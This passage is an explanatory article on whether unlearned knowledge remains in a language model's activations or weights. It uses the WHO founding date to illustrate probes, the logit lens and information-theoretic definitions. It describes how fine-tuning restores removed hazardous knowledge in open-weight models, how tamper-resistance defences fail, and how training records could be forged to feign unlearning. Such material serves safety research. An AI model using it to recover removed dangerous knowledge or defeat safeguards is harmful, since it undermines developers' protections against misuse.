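# Whether knowledge is present in a model's activations or in its weights

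## Weights, activations and what it means to remove knowledge

A large language model is a program that predicts how a text continues. Its behaviour depends on its weights, a very large set of numbers that training adjusts and that stay fixed afterwards. When the model processes a prompt, it uses the weights and the words of the prompt to compute further numbers, its activations, which exist only for that computation. One can test whether a model contains a piece of knowledge by looking for it in the activations or in the weights. The two searches sometimes give different results, because a fact can leave no readable trace in the activations on normal prompts but still be recoverable from the weights with little effort.

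This matters in AI safety, where developers try to remove dangerous knowledge, such as knowledge about pathogens, from trained models before releasing them. Whether they have succeeded depends on whether they look at the model's activations or its weights. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, explained the difficulty with a harmless fact, the founding of the World Health Organization (WHO) in 1948. The date is a good running example because a model that was never trained on it could guess the decade but would be unlikely to guess the year.

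### From a prompt to a prediction

Given the prompt "The World Health Organization was founded in", a language model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It then replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers learned for that token during training. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, these vectors pass through a stack of layers. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studies a model that has 32 layers and keeps a vector of 4,096 numbers at every position in the text.

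Each layer adds two things to each vector. An attention step brings in information from earlier positions, so that the vector at "Organization" can take up what stands at "World" and "Health". A feed-forward step then works on each position separately. In the notation of *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026), the update at one position is

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{MHA}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{FFN}}$$

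where $h_\ell$ is the vector after layer $\ell$ and the two $\Delta$ terms are the contributions of attention and of the feed-forward step. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. Its successive values are activations, and so are the intermediate results inside each step.

After the last layer, $L$, the model normalises the final vector (LN below) and multiplies it by an output matrix $W_U$. This gives one score for every token in the vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

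$$p(\text{next token} \mid \text{prompt}) = \text{softmax}(W_U\,\text{LN}(h_L))$$

A model with good knowledge of the subject puts most of the probability on 1948. (Some models split a year into several tokens and predict them in turn.) The model computes the prediction from the vector at the last position, here the word "in". Each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, so the last position is the only one with access to the whole prompt and the natural place to look for the year before the model outputs it.

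This process doesn't change the weights. A different prompt produces different activations from the same weights, so the activations on any one prompt show what the weights compute in a single case. Llama 3 8B, the model in most of Deeb and Roger's experiments, has roughly eight billion weights, which determine its response to every possible prompt. Its residual stream takes only about 131,000 values per position, 4,096 at each of 32 layers.

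### Fine-tuning and unlearning

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model, usually on much less text than it was first trained on. At each step, an optimisation procedure compares the model's predictions with the text and adjusts the weights slightly to improve the predictions. Companies use fine-tuning to turn a raw text predictor into an assistant, and anyone else who has the weights can use it for their own purposes.

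Unlearning is an attempt to change a trained model so that it no longer has specified knowledge. Most methods are forms of fine-tuning with an unusual goal. The developer assembles a forget set, which covers the knowledge that should go, and a retain set, which covers what should stay. One simple method, gradient difference, minimises

$$\text{Loss} = -\text{Loss}_{\text{forget}} + \alpha \cdot \text{Loss}_{\text{retain}}$$

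The minus sign rewards the model for predicting the forget set badly, and the developer uses $\alpha$ to set how important it is to preserve everything else. For historical dates, Deeb and Roger used a forget set of major twentieth-century events with their years and a retain set of educational web pages. Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), a common method in this literature, instead disturbs the middle-layer activations on texts about the target topic.

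Researchers usually test the removal of hazardous knowledge with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, or WMDP. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) published it together with RMU in *The WMDP Benchmark*. The conference version has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security. Experts wrote questions on topics close to dangerous knowledge and left out anything they judged sensitive in itself. Each question has four options, so guessing gives 25%. Evaluators count the letter from A to D that receives the highest score from the model as its answer, so a model that would decline the question in conversation is still graded. WMDP is still in use, and *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) tests a new unlearning method on it, with topic papers as the forget set and Wikipedia text as the retain set.

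RMU did well by this measure. When Li and colleagues applied it to Zephyr-7B, an open model, accuracy fell from 63.7% to 31.2% on the biosecurity questions and from 44.0% to 28.2% on the cybersecurity questions. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%. A score near 25% shows that the model no longer picks out the right letter, but several internal states could produce that result. A low score straight after unlearning can reflect "suppression or obfuscation rather than durable removal," according to *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026).

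### Three questions about the WHO date

We can ask three separate questions about a fact. Does the model output it in reply to an ordinary input, meaning a prompt of the kind users and evaluators send, which contains neither the answer nor a secret trigger? Can a researcher read it from the activations on such inputs, for instance with a probe, a small decoder fitted to predict a property from activations? Can someone who has the weights recover it by any procedure, with much less effort than learning it without the weights?

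The table gives the answers one would expect for the WHO date in four imaginary models.

| Model | Outputs 1948 | 1948 readable from activations | 1948 recoverable from weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on text that gives the date | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The same model, fine-tuned to decline questions about dates | No | Probably | Yes |
| The same model, after unlearning that disturbs its activations | No | No | Often |
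| Trained on text that never gives the date | No, except by a lucky guess | No | No |

There is good evidence that a model's activations can contain knowledge missing from its output, even when nobody has tried to suppress it. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) tested three open models on about 1,700 factual questions, such as who wrote a book or which label released a record. The researchers collected 1,000 sampled answers per question and trained a linear classifier to tell right answers from wrong ones using the activations. The classifier ranked right answers above wrong ones more reliably than any score they derived from the models' output probabilities, with an average relative gap of 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. For 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the correct answer first even though the model had not produced it in any of its 1,000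 attempts.

The classifier in that study read activations while the model processed a question together with a candidate answer. It measured whether the activations mark a supplied answer as correct, which is easier to detect than the answer itself at the end of a question given alone. In the WHO example, it would be easier to detect that the activations mark a supplied "1948" as correct than to find 1948 in the vector at "in".

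The unlearning method RMU shows why failing to find knowledge in a model's activations does not establish that it is gone from the weights. Li and colleagues trained linear probes on half of the WMDP questions and tested them on the other half, at every layer of the unlearned models. The prompts listed the four options without marking the right one. The probes did only slightly better than chance, and Li and colleagues concluded that RMU does more than hide the information superficially. Deeb and Roger then fine-tuned unlearned models on some of the removed facts and tested them on other removed facts that could not be inferred from the first group. For knowledge acquired in the models' original training, accuracy on the second group recovered to at least 88% of what the original model reached after the same fine-tuning, both for RMU and for the other methods they tried.

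Deeb and Roger explain what it would take to remove the date of the WHO's founding by comparing two possible histories. Suppose that the WHO had been founded in 1949 instead of 1948, that the training text had reported this, and that developers had trained the model and applied the unlearning method in exactly the same way. If the method removes the date, the final weights should not differ between the two histories, except by the chance variation found between any two training runs. If someone could tell from the weights alone which history had produced them, the date would still be there, however the model responds to questions. The example uses adjacent years because general knowledge rules out most dates for an international health agency, and a model could rule those out without having stored the date.

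### What changes when the weights are public

A company that keeps a model's weights private controls access to the model. It can filter prompts and answers, watch for misuse, and withdraw the model if problems emerge. For such a company, the first question covers much of the risk, though customers who can fine-tune the model also have some control over its weights. Li and colleagues mainly had this setting in mind. They noted that a provider can always apply unlearning immediately before deploying a model, and stated that their work did not address relearning in openly released models.

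An open-weight model is one whose weights anybody can download. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) explains that anyone who has the weights can switch off external filters and modify the model itself, such as by fine-tuning it, merging it with another model or deleting some of its weights. It also explains that the developer cannot take back a release. In April 2025 OpenAI replaced an update of its private model GPT-4o after outside evaluators found that the update flattered users and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than three million times a month.

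A test that uses only ordinary prompts, or only the activations they produce, examines the model as its developer left it, but anyone who has the weights can change them. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) therefore treats fine-tuning that restores knowledge as the most practically relevant threat for open-weight models.

Tamper-resistant training is meant to counter this threat by keeping a safeguard in place when others fine-tune the model, but its success so far has been modest. According to Casper and colleagues, developers often report that their defences withstand fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of examples, but the best lasted several hundred steps when other teams tested them. Even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Other researchers intervene earlier, while the model is first learning from text. In *DETER*, Glarou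 and Jaggi (2026) left medical material out of the training text and also trained the model against it during this phase. To match an unfiltered model, their one-billion-weight model then needed over 20 times as much medical text in fine-tuning as a model trained with filtering alone.

One can fairly object that complete removal asks for too much, since a developer only needs dangerous knowledge to be hard enough to obtain. Deeb and Roger grant that making information hard to access could in principle suffice, but they prefer the stricter standard because people tend to overestimate how hard access is until someone finds a new way to get the information. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) proved in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* that even the absence of information from a released model does not by itself guarantee slow fine-tuning,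 because the speed at which a model learns from new data depends on other properties of its weights. So a developer has to ask separately whether the knowledge is still there and how hard it would be to obtain.

### Facts and skills

The WHO date is an isolated fact, as are the years Pac-Man was released (1980) and Juan Carlos I became King of Spain (1975), both of which appear in Deeb and Roger's data. Knowing one of these years doesn't help anyone work out the others, so if a model gives the right one after fine-tuning on unrelated dates, the most likely source is its own weights.

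That inference is harder to make for skills. Working out the result of a short program, for example, draws on the programming language's syntax, arithmetic and many common patterns, all of which also occur in texts that no developer would want to remove. A model that loses this skill and regains it after a little training may have kept it hidden in the weights or rebuilt it from what remained. Casper and colleagues cite research in which language models inferred general knowledge from separate pieces of information in their training data, and they leave open whether dangerous abilities could arise from harmless text in this way. Similarly, a model whose training text left out material on biological threats could still answer questions about them by reading a relevant textbook or scientific paper included in the prompt.

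The line between facts and skills is not sharp. Someone who forgot Python's syntax could not write Python, so removing enough facts can also remove a skill. But the tests work best on facts, and Deeb and Roger say they could not readily divide an ability such as coding into parts that reveal nothing about one another. For the same reason, they removed the WMDP questions that tested skills or overlapped with others. Their filter was deliberately aggressive and also discarded many sound questions, leaving 785 of the 3,260 on biology and cybersecurity. A recovered score on the full benchmark could come partly from questions that reveal the answers to others, so it is weaker evidence about what the weights contain than a recovered score on a list of unrelated dates.

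## Defining presence in activations and presence in weights

The claim that a fact, such as the WHO's founding date, is "present" in a model is vague unless it specifies which prompts count, who is trying to read the fact and how much effort they may spend. *Where is the Information in a Deep Neural Network?* (Achille, Paolini and Soatto, 2019) distinguishes a network's weights, which represent the past data it was trained on, from its activations, which represent inputs it receives afterwards. If the prompt doesn't supply the date, the activations can only get it from the weights.

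### One bit about a date

Suppose that someone knows the WHO dates from either 1948 or 1949 and finds the two equally likely. Let $Y$ be the right answer. This person's uncertainty, called the entropy $H(Y)$, is one bit. If seeing some other quantity $Z$ leaves an average uncertainty of $H(Y \mid Z)$, the reduction is the mutual information:

$$I(Y;Z) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid Z)$$

The mutual information between $Z$ and $Y$ equals one bit if $Z$ determines $Y$ and zero if $Z$ is statistically independent of $Y$. Claude Shannon's definition puts no limit on the computation needed to work out $Y$ from $Z$.

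Mutual information makes sense only for quantities that vary. One can vary the question put to a single model, so that $Y$ is the year of whichever event the prompt names, or train models on different histories and ask them all the same question, so that $Y$ is 1948 in some training runs and 1949 in others. Most probing experiments vary the question, because this requires only one model.

Shannon's measure is not very informative about activations when the model is fixed. Each event has one year, so a decoder with no limits can recover the year from anything that identifies the event. Activations usually identify the prompt, even in a network with random weights, so by this measure an untrained network would "contain" the founding date of every organisation it was asked about. Achille and colleagues describe a related problem, which is that the mutual information between a trained network's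 input and output is degenerate, or infinite, because the network computes a deterministic function of its input. They used measures based on coding length instead. For activations, the usual remedy is to restrict the decoder.

### Reading a fact from activations

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, started from an example in espionage. Encrypted messages intercepted from an opponent have high mutual information with the opponent's plans, since unlimited computation would decrypt them, but they are of no use to anyone who can't do that computation. Xu and colleagues therefore defined information relative to a predictive family $\mathcal{V}$, the set of decoders that an observer is able to use. Each decoder $f$ takes an observation $z$, or no observation at all ($\varnothing$), and assigns a probability to every possible answer.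 The observer's uncertainty is the lowest average penalty that any decoder in the family achieves:

$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid Z) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 f[z](y)\right]$$

Usable information is the improvement that the observation brings:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(Z \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid Z)$$

Without an observation, the best strategy for the WHO question is to give each year a probability of one half, which incurs a penalty of one bit. If the best probe in the family always gives the right year a probability of 0.9, its penalty is about 0.15 bits, so the activations hold about 0.85 bits of usable information. The definition also requires that the observer be able to ignore the observation, so usable information is never negative. When the family contains every possible decoder, usable information equals mutual information.

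No computation on $Z$ can increase its Shannon mutual information with $Y$, a result known as the data processing inequality, but computation can increase usable information, as decryption does. *Data Checklist* (2024) explains that such processing creates no new information and only makes existing information easier to use. A linear probe may therefore fail at an early layer of a network and succeed at a later one, after the network has processed the input further.

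The definition of activation-level presence depends on a choice of four things: a distribution of ordinary inputs, a set of layers and token positions, a family of decoders and a threshold in bits. A fact is present if the usable information about the answer, averaged over the inputs, exceeds the threshold at one or more of those layers and positions. One successful probe establishes presence, but establishing absence requires ruling out every decoder in the family at every chosen layer and position. Even then, the conclusion covers only that family and those inputs.

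Whether a model's activations appear to contain knowledge can depend on the decoder. In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of reading the hidden vectors of unlearned models. Linear probes that pick among multiple-choice options suggest that the unlearning method RMU removes the knowledge. The researchers also fitted a decoder at each layer to write answers in free text, training it on part of the forget set and testing it on the rest. It recovered substantial content from models that appear to have lost the knowledge when tested with the multiple-choice probe. For example, when asked in which year the television presenter Paul O'Grady hosted a stag party for Elton John and David Furnish, a model unlearned with NPO answered 2004, but the decoder at layer 28 gave the correct year, 2005. This one example is weak evidence, since a decoder that favours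 recent years will sometimes be right, but the researchers found the same pattern across three benchmarks.

For this reason, a probe's score is best treated as a lower bound on what the activations contain. For example, in *Layer-Wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026) tried to reconstruct each layer's input from its output in image-recognition networks, first with a linear decoder and then with progressively wider nonlinear ones. Where a layer compressed its input, wider decoders kept recovering more. They also ran the decoders on layers with random weights, to separate what training had added from what the architecture passes through without training.

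Language models need a similar correction, because some of the information a probe extracts comes from the wording of the prompt. For example, a probe could learn from other events that names containing "atomic" tend to belong to the middle of the century. Conditional usable information removes this contribution. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes it as a measure of only what an observation adds beyond another variable, which here would be the text of the prompt.

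Activation-level presence is also distinct from what the model outputs. Reisizadeh and colleagues proved that a model's output layer can hide a signal that its hidden vectors carry. Suppose the date shifts the final hidden vector along a direction $v$, and this shift raises every token's score by the same amount. The softmax function depends only on differences between scores, so the output probabilities are the same for 1948 and 1949, although the hidden vectors differ.

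The theorem's lower limit on the information in the hidden vector is not strictly comparable to its upper limit on the information in the output, because Reisizadeh and colleagues take the prompt as given only when they measure the output. Some of the information they attribute to the hidden vector could therefore be there only because the vector identifies the question. This does not affect their argument about the direction $v$ or their experiments with decoders on held-out questions.

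### Recovering a fact from weights

The weight-level definition allows any kind of procedure. Someone with the weights can fine-tune the model, edit individual weights, search for unusual prompts or analyse the weights without running the model. The definition therefore has to limit the resources the procedure may use and the information it may start with.

Let $D$ be the outside information that the procedure receives, such as general text and other facts, none of which states or implies the tested answer. Let $C(\theta, D)$ be the least computation with which a procedure can use the weights $\theta$ and $D$ to name the right answer with some required probability, say 95%. Let $C(D)$ be the least computation needed without the weights. The fact is present in the weights, for a budget $B$, if

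$$C(\theta, D) \le B \quad \text{and} \quad C(\theta, D) \ll C(D)$$

The designer must fix the procedure before learning the answer, and the procedure must work across different possible answers. It should return 1948 for a model whose training text gave 1948, and 1949 for a model whose text gave 1949. Without these requirements, a program that just prints "1948" would qualify, because it is right every time and takes almost no computation, even though it never reads the weights. In practice, experimenters test one procedure on many facts that they did not use to design it.

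For an isolated date, the comparison with $C(D)$ is easy to pass. If the outside information leaves 1948 and 1949 equally likely, no amount of computation will make a guess more than 50% likely to be right, so any procedure that works must be using the weights. The fact then counts as present if the procedure fits within the budget. The comparison matters more for skills, because someone could train another model on general text to write short programs. They would need to show that using the weights in question takes much less computation.

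The condition on outside information excludes a misleading kind of recovery. Rosati and colleagues measure recovery time as the number of fine-tuning updates needed to bring the error on a chosen dataset below a threshold, given a specified set of trainable weights, optimiser and step size. They construct a model that contains no information about the removed answers and still recovers in a single update. One layer of the model computes $Z = W\varphi(x) + b$ from fixed features $\varphi(x)$ of the input. Removal sets $W$ to zero and $b$ to a constant. Every input then produces the same vector, so no decoder can read an answer from it.

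However, the features beneath that layer are intact and the fine-tuning data include the answers, so a single fine-tuning step can be enough to connect the two. The model learns the answers from the new data, and it learns them quickly because it already has the features it needs. A developer would still worry about a model like this, but its speed is not evidence that the answers were in its weights. To get that evidence, experimenters need to retrain the model on related facts and test it on facts left out of the retraining, or compare it with a control model that never learned the answers.

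### Deeb and Roger's strict criterion

Deeb and Roger set a stricter standard that involves neither a budget nor a particular procedure. Let $\theta$ be the weights after the original training and $U$ the unlearning method, so that $U(\theta)$ are the weights after unlearning. The method has fully removed the answer $Y$ if and only if

$$I(U(\theta); Y) = 0$$

This formalizes the comparison between a history in which the WHO was founded in 1948 and one in which it was founded in 1949. Zero mutual information means that the unlearned weights have the same probability distribution in both histories. If the two histories are equally likely beforehand, even an ideal analyst who studies the weights will identify the right one only half the time. With 0.01 bits of mutual information, that analyst will be right at most about 56% of the time.

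The criterion needs a distribution over training runs because a single model has only one set of weights. Those weights are constant, and a constant has zero mutual information with everything, including facts that the model reproduces without error. Rosati and colleagues make the same point about the information between weights and training data, which they attribute to the "experiment" of sampling data and training on them. Estimating this mutual information directly would require training many models on both versions of history, which nobody can afford for a large language model. For a finished model, one has to measure instead how well particular procedures recover facts of the same kind.

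Randomness within each history also matters. If training were deterministic, changing 1948 to 1949 in a single document would probably alter the last decimal places of many weights. Unless unlearning reversed all of those changes, an analyst who could rerun the process would know which history had occurred, and the mutual information would be a full bit. Real training uses random starting weights and a random order of examples, which can make these small differences unpredictable. This is why Deeb and Roger require that the weights not be *predictably* different.

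Even so, a faint trace in the weights counts as presence. Rosati and colleagues give the example of a model whose single weight starts at zero. The model sees one example labelled $+1$ or $-1$, then many harmless examples labelled 0. With a step size of 0.1, the first example moves the weight to $+0.1$ or $-0.1$, and each harmless example shrinks it by a tenth. After 50 harmless examples, the weight is about $+0.0005$ or $-0.0005$. The model's output is then very close to zero in both cases, so its behaviour hardly reflects the first label, but the sign of the weight still matches that label exactly. The mutual information between the label and the weight remains one bit throughout, though rounding the weight to two decimal places would erase it.

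The criterion suits only facts that cannot be inferred from the rest of the training text, and Deeb and Roger restrict it to questions that are practically impossible to guess. Suppose the retained text says the WHO turned 75 in 2023. Even if the method deleted every trace of the sentences that state the founding year, the weights would still differ between the two histories, because the anniversary would differ too. The developer would have to remove the anniversary as well to satisfy the criterion.

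### The same weights from different data

Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) argued in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that the same weights can arise from training with or without a given example. They concluded that unlearning an example cannot be defined simply as having weights that could have come from training without it.

At each training step, the optimisation procedure averages the adjustments computed from a small batch of examples, and different batches can produce nearly the same average. A dishonest developer can therefore take the record of a training run and replace each batch containing the unwanted example with another that produces almost the same update. Thudi and colleagues call this forging. The new record describes a plausible run that never used the example but ends at the same weights. By the simpler definition, the developer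 has unlearned the example without changing the model. Thudi and colleagues concluded that unlearning is a property of the algorithm that produced the weights, and that only an audit of the process could verify it.

Later work found forging harder than this suggests. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (Suliman, Halimi and colleagues, 2024) compared the errors in forged updates with the small numerical differences that appear when someone honestly repeats the same computation. The errors in the forged updates were often several orders of magnitude larger, so an auditor could easily detect them. *The Measure of Deception* (Dixit, Hui and Saab, 2025) proved that, for several kinds of model, only a vanishingly small share of all possible examples can imitate a given update.

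An auditor who can see the training record can rely on these results, but someone who downloads an open-weight model gets only the weights. For simple learning methods, it is easy to find different training sets that produce exactly the same weights. Radić, Singhal and Sanyal (2026), in *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization*, consider a learner that stores only the smallest positive example it has seen. It stores 3 whether it was trained on 3 and 5 or on 3 and 9. If it is then asked to forget 3, it should store 5 in the first case and 9 in the second, but the stored model is identical in both cases and so can't be used to determine which number is correct.

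Deeb and Roger's criterion avoids the problem in two ways. First, it compares the distributions of weights that a fixed training procedure produces, so it does not matter that some particular weights could have come from either history. The procedure has to stay fixed because, as Thudi and colleagues point out, a forger who could also choose how often to draw each substitute batch could match the distributions too. Second, the criterion concerns an answer, whereas Thudi and colleagues were concerned with a training example. If a hundred documents give the WHO's founding year, removing one may make no difference to the weights, and the other ninety-nine still teach the model the date. In Deeb and Roger's alternative history, all hundred documents say 1949.

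### Why a readable fact must be in the weights

If a fact is readable from activations on ordinary inputs, it is also in the weights. To prove this, let $X$ be a prompt and let $h = f(X, \theta)$ be the activations that the model computes from it. Assume that $X$ is independent of the pair $(Y, \theta)$, so that the prompt gives no hint of the answer or of how training turned out. Then

$$I(Y; h \mid X) \le I(Y; \theta \mid X) = I(Y; \theta)$$

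The inequality is the data processing inequality again. Given the prompt, the activations are a function of the weights, and computing a function cannot add information. The equality holds because the prompt is independent of the answer and the weights, so knowing it does not change the relation between them. The proof also works if $X$ stands for a million prompts and $h$ for all the activations they produce. For an unlearned model, $U(\theta)$ replaces $\theta$. If a method meets Deeb and Roger's criterion, no probe of any kind can read the date from any layer on prompts that are independent of the answer and the weights.

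The prompt must be independent of the answer and the weights jointly, not just of each separately. Suppose that during training someone tosses a coin and stores the WHO bit in the weights unchanged if it lands heads, but reversed if it lands tails. The date can't be inferred from the weights alone or from the result of the toss alone. But if the prompt contains the result, the model can undo the reversal and produce the right year. The activations then hold one bit of information about the date, while the weights hold none. Ordinary inputs exclude this case because, by definition, they contain neither the answer nor a secret trigger.

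The same reasoning applies to easy recovery. One way to recover a fact from the weights is to run the model on the prompt, take the vector at the chosen layer and apply a probe. This takes one pass through the model, plus the work of fitting the probe. So a fact that a small probe can read from the activations is also easy to recover from the weights, provided that the effort allowed covers both the pass and the fitting.

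It matters what the probe learned while it was being fitted. Suppose that its training data $D$ consist of other events and their years. The model may have seen those events in training too, so $D$ is not independent of the weights. As long as the prompts are independent of everything else, the probe's prediction $\hat{y}$ satisfies

$$I(Y; \hat{y} \mid X, D) \le I(Y; \theta \mid D)$$

The right-hand side is the information the weights add about the WHO date, given the other dates. If $D$ includes the WHO date itself, the weights add nothing, and both sides are zero however accurate the probe is. Such a probe has memorised the answer and uses the activations only to identify the question, so its accuracy is not evidence that the model knows the date. The tested fact must also be one that the probe can't infer from the other facts.

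### A bit behind a closed gate

The converse is false: a fact can be in the weights and easy to recover without appearing in activations on ordinary inputs. A network with two weights is enough to show this. It takes a number $x$ as its input and computes

$$h_1 = \max(0,\, x - c), \qquad h_2 = s \cdot h_1$$

The weight $s$ records the date, with $+1$ for 1948 and $-1$ for 1949. The weight $c$ acts as a gate. Suppose $c$ is 10 and ordinary inputs lie between 0 and 10. Then $h_1$ is zero on every ordinary input, so $h_2$ is also zero, whatever the value of $s$. The activations are the same in both histories, and $I(Y; h \mid X) = 0$. An input of 11 would make $h_2$ equal to $s$, but the model never receives one.

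A more powerful probe doesn't help here because the activations behind a closed gate contain nothing to decode. Reisizadeh and colleagues could recover more by changing the decoder because the hidden vectors in their models still contained the content in some form. Someone with the weights, however, can read the sign of $s$ directly, or change $c$ from 10 to $-1$ and run the network on any ordinary input. The weights hold one bit, $I(Y;\theta) = 1$, which is very easy to extract.

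Real networks are harder to read, so researchers also study unlearning in small ones. In *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026) applied standard unlearning methods to two-layer networks whose weights they could inspect directly. They could check whether a method removed a concept or only inhibited its expression, without inferring this from a probe or fine-tuning.

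### A bit under encryption

A fact can also be present in Shannon's sense when recovering it would take more computation than anyone has available. In public-key encryption, anyone can encrypt a message with a public key, but decrypting it requires the matching private key. A developer could generate a key pair, encrypt the WHO bit with the public key, store the public key and the encrypted bit among the weights, and destroy the private key. The encryption must include some randomness, because otherwise anyone could encrypt both possible answers with the public key and see which result matched.

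With unlimited computation, one could try every private key until finding the one that matches the public key, and then decrypt the bit. The weights therefore determine the answer, and $I(Y;\theta)$ is one bit, the same as for the gated network. But if the encryption is secure, no procedure with a realistic amount of computation will predict the bit noticeably better than random guessing. Xu and colleagues make the same distinction with the encryption scheme RSA, where an encrypted text has exactly as much Shannon information as the original but almost no usable information for someone who can only read ordinary language.

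This example shows why the weight-level definition needs a budget as well as a comparison. No amount of computation would recover the encrypted bit without the weights. A search through the keys would eventually recover it with the weights, though that might take longer than the age of the universe. So the encrypted bit passes the comparison and fails only on the budget, because the public key determines the private key and the only obstacle is the work of finding it. In the earlier coin-toss example, even unlimited computation can't recover the lost result, because the stored bit fits both answers equally well.

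For a fact that the prompt, the outside information and the probe's training data all leave open, the three kinds of presence form an order:

$$\text{readable from activations} \;\Rightarrow\; \text{cheaply recoverable from weights} \;\Rightarrow\; \text{present in Shannon's sense}$$

If the outside information includes other facts, the last term means information that the weights add to those facts. The gated bit shows that the first arrow cannot be reversed, and the encrypted bit shows the same for the second. A successful probe therefore establishes all three, while a failed probe leaves the other two open. The amount of computation needed to recover a fact can also change after a model's release. If someone broke the encryption scheme, recovering the WHO date would take little computation, even though the weights had not changed.

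## Testing activations with probes

A probing test runs a finished model on chosen prompts, records its activations and measures how well a small decoder can read the right answers from them. Tests of the same unlearning method can give opposite results because the outcome depends on the prompts, layer, decoder and baseline as well as the model.

### From prompts to a baseline

The experimenter starts by choosing prompts. For the WHO date, these could be "The World Health Organization was founded in" and several rewordings. The rewordings matter because some unlearning methods suppress a fact only in the wording used during unlearning. *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026) compared unlearned models with reference models retrained without the facts. Some unlearned models matched the reference models on the trained wordings but still held the facts when asked rephrased questions.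 On those questions, they scored on average 2.82 nats (about 4 bits) below the level for facts never learned. A lower score means that the model gives the right answer a higher probability. That experiment measured outputs, but a probing test that uses only one wording can miss a fact for the same reason.

When the prompt is a bare question, researchers usually probe the last token position, and they generally fit a separate probe at every layer. Reporting only the best layer inflates the result, because the highest of 32 noisy scores is probably due partly to luck. To avoid this, researchers can pick the layer using one set of facts and report the score on another.

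Most probes are linear. In the form used by Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, a linear probe computes

$$p(y \mid h_\ell) = \text{softmax}(A h_\ell + b)$$

where $h_\ell$ is the activation vector at layer $\ell$. The matrix $A$ has one row for each possible answer, and $b$ has one constant for each. Fitting adjusts $A$ and $b$ to make the right answers more probable and leaves the model's weights alone. With vectors of 4,096 numbers, a probe that chooses among the hundred years of a century has about 410,000 adjustable numbers and needs examples of every year. A probe that chooses among four options has about 16,000, which makes multiple-choice questions easier to work with.

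The experimenter fits the probe on some facts and tests it on others. All prompts about one fact must go on the same side of the split, or the probe will be tested on facts it was fitted on. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) took this precaution with pictures by keeping all the questions about each picture, and all its noisy copies, in the same part of the data.

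The last step is to compare the score with a baseline. Guessing among four options gives 25%, but that baseline is too low if the questions contain clues. According to *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026), a successful probe gives a lower bound on what the activations carry only if one compares its accuracy with what it would score without that information.

In 2024, two tests of this kind reached different conclusions. *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs* fitted probes at the last position of every layer in a version of Llama 2 that others had trained to forget the Harry Potter books. The probes found the right answer in many cases where the model answered wrongly. Li and colleagues found that linear probes on RMU models did little better than chance. The Harry Potter method trained the model to write other text, while RMU trains directly on the activations. Later work, most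 of it from 2026, has tested whether stronger or differently designed decoders change the result for RMU.

### The logit lens

The logit lens requires no fitting. It passes the vector from an intermediate layer through the model's own output layer:

$$p_\ell(\text{next token} \mid \text{prompt}) = \text{softmax}(W_U\,\text{LN}(h_\ell))$$

At the last layer, the lens gives the model's actual prediction. At an earlier layer, it gives the prediction the model would make if the remaining layers added nothing. If 1948 has a high probability at layer 20 and a low one at layer 32, the later layers have suppressed it. The experimenter supplies no answers, so the lens can't have learned the date from labeled examples.

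The logit lens often misses information in the activations because earlier layers may represent the same content along directions other than those $W_U$ decodes. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reported that the logit lens failed to give plausible predictions for two open models, BLOOM and GPT-Neo. The paper's tuned lens first applies a fitted linear correction, $A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell$, to bring the vector closer to its final form. The correction does not always help. *TULIP* (2026) describes an unlearning method that chooses which layers to edit for each input and needs to locate a boundary between layers for each answer. The plain logit lens located this boundary more accurately than the tuned lens or a newer alternative, the J-lens.

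Some unlearning studies have concluded too much from a probe that found little. *FALCON* (2025) applied the logit lens to an unlearned version of the open model Yi-6B-Chat, recovered little, and took this as evidence of more permanent removal. But the logit lens can only find content that the output layer can translate into words. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) reports that the lens fails to recover forgotten knowledge once an unlearning method has altered the activations, whereas changes to the weights, including fine-tuning, often restored accuracy to near its original level.

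A blank reading can also come from general damage to the model. *Layer-Targeted Multilingual Knowledge Erasure in Large Language Models* (2026) compared unlearning at different depths. Editing layers 9 and 16 reduced recall of the target facts through the lens to 1.50% in English and 1.18% in Hindi. Editing layer 30 left the facts about as readable as before. Editing layer 2 degraded the model's activations for other languages as a whole, so a low reading there is weak evidence about any particular fact.

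### How a probe can succeed without the model's knowledge

A probe can also give a false positive. The probe may have learned the fact during its own training, or the fact may have been in the prompt.

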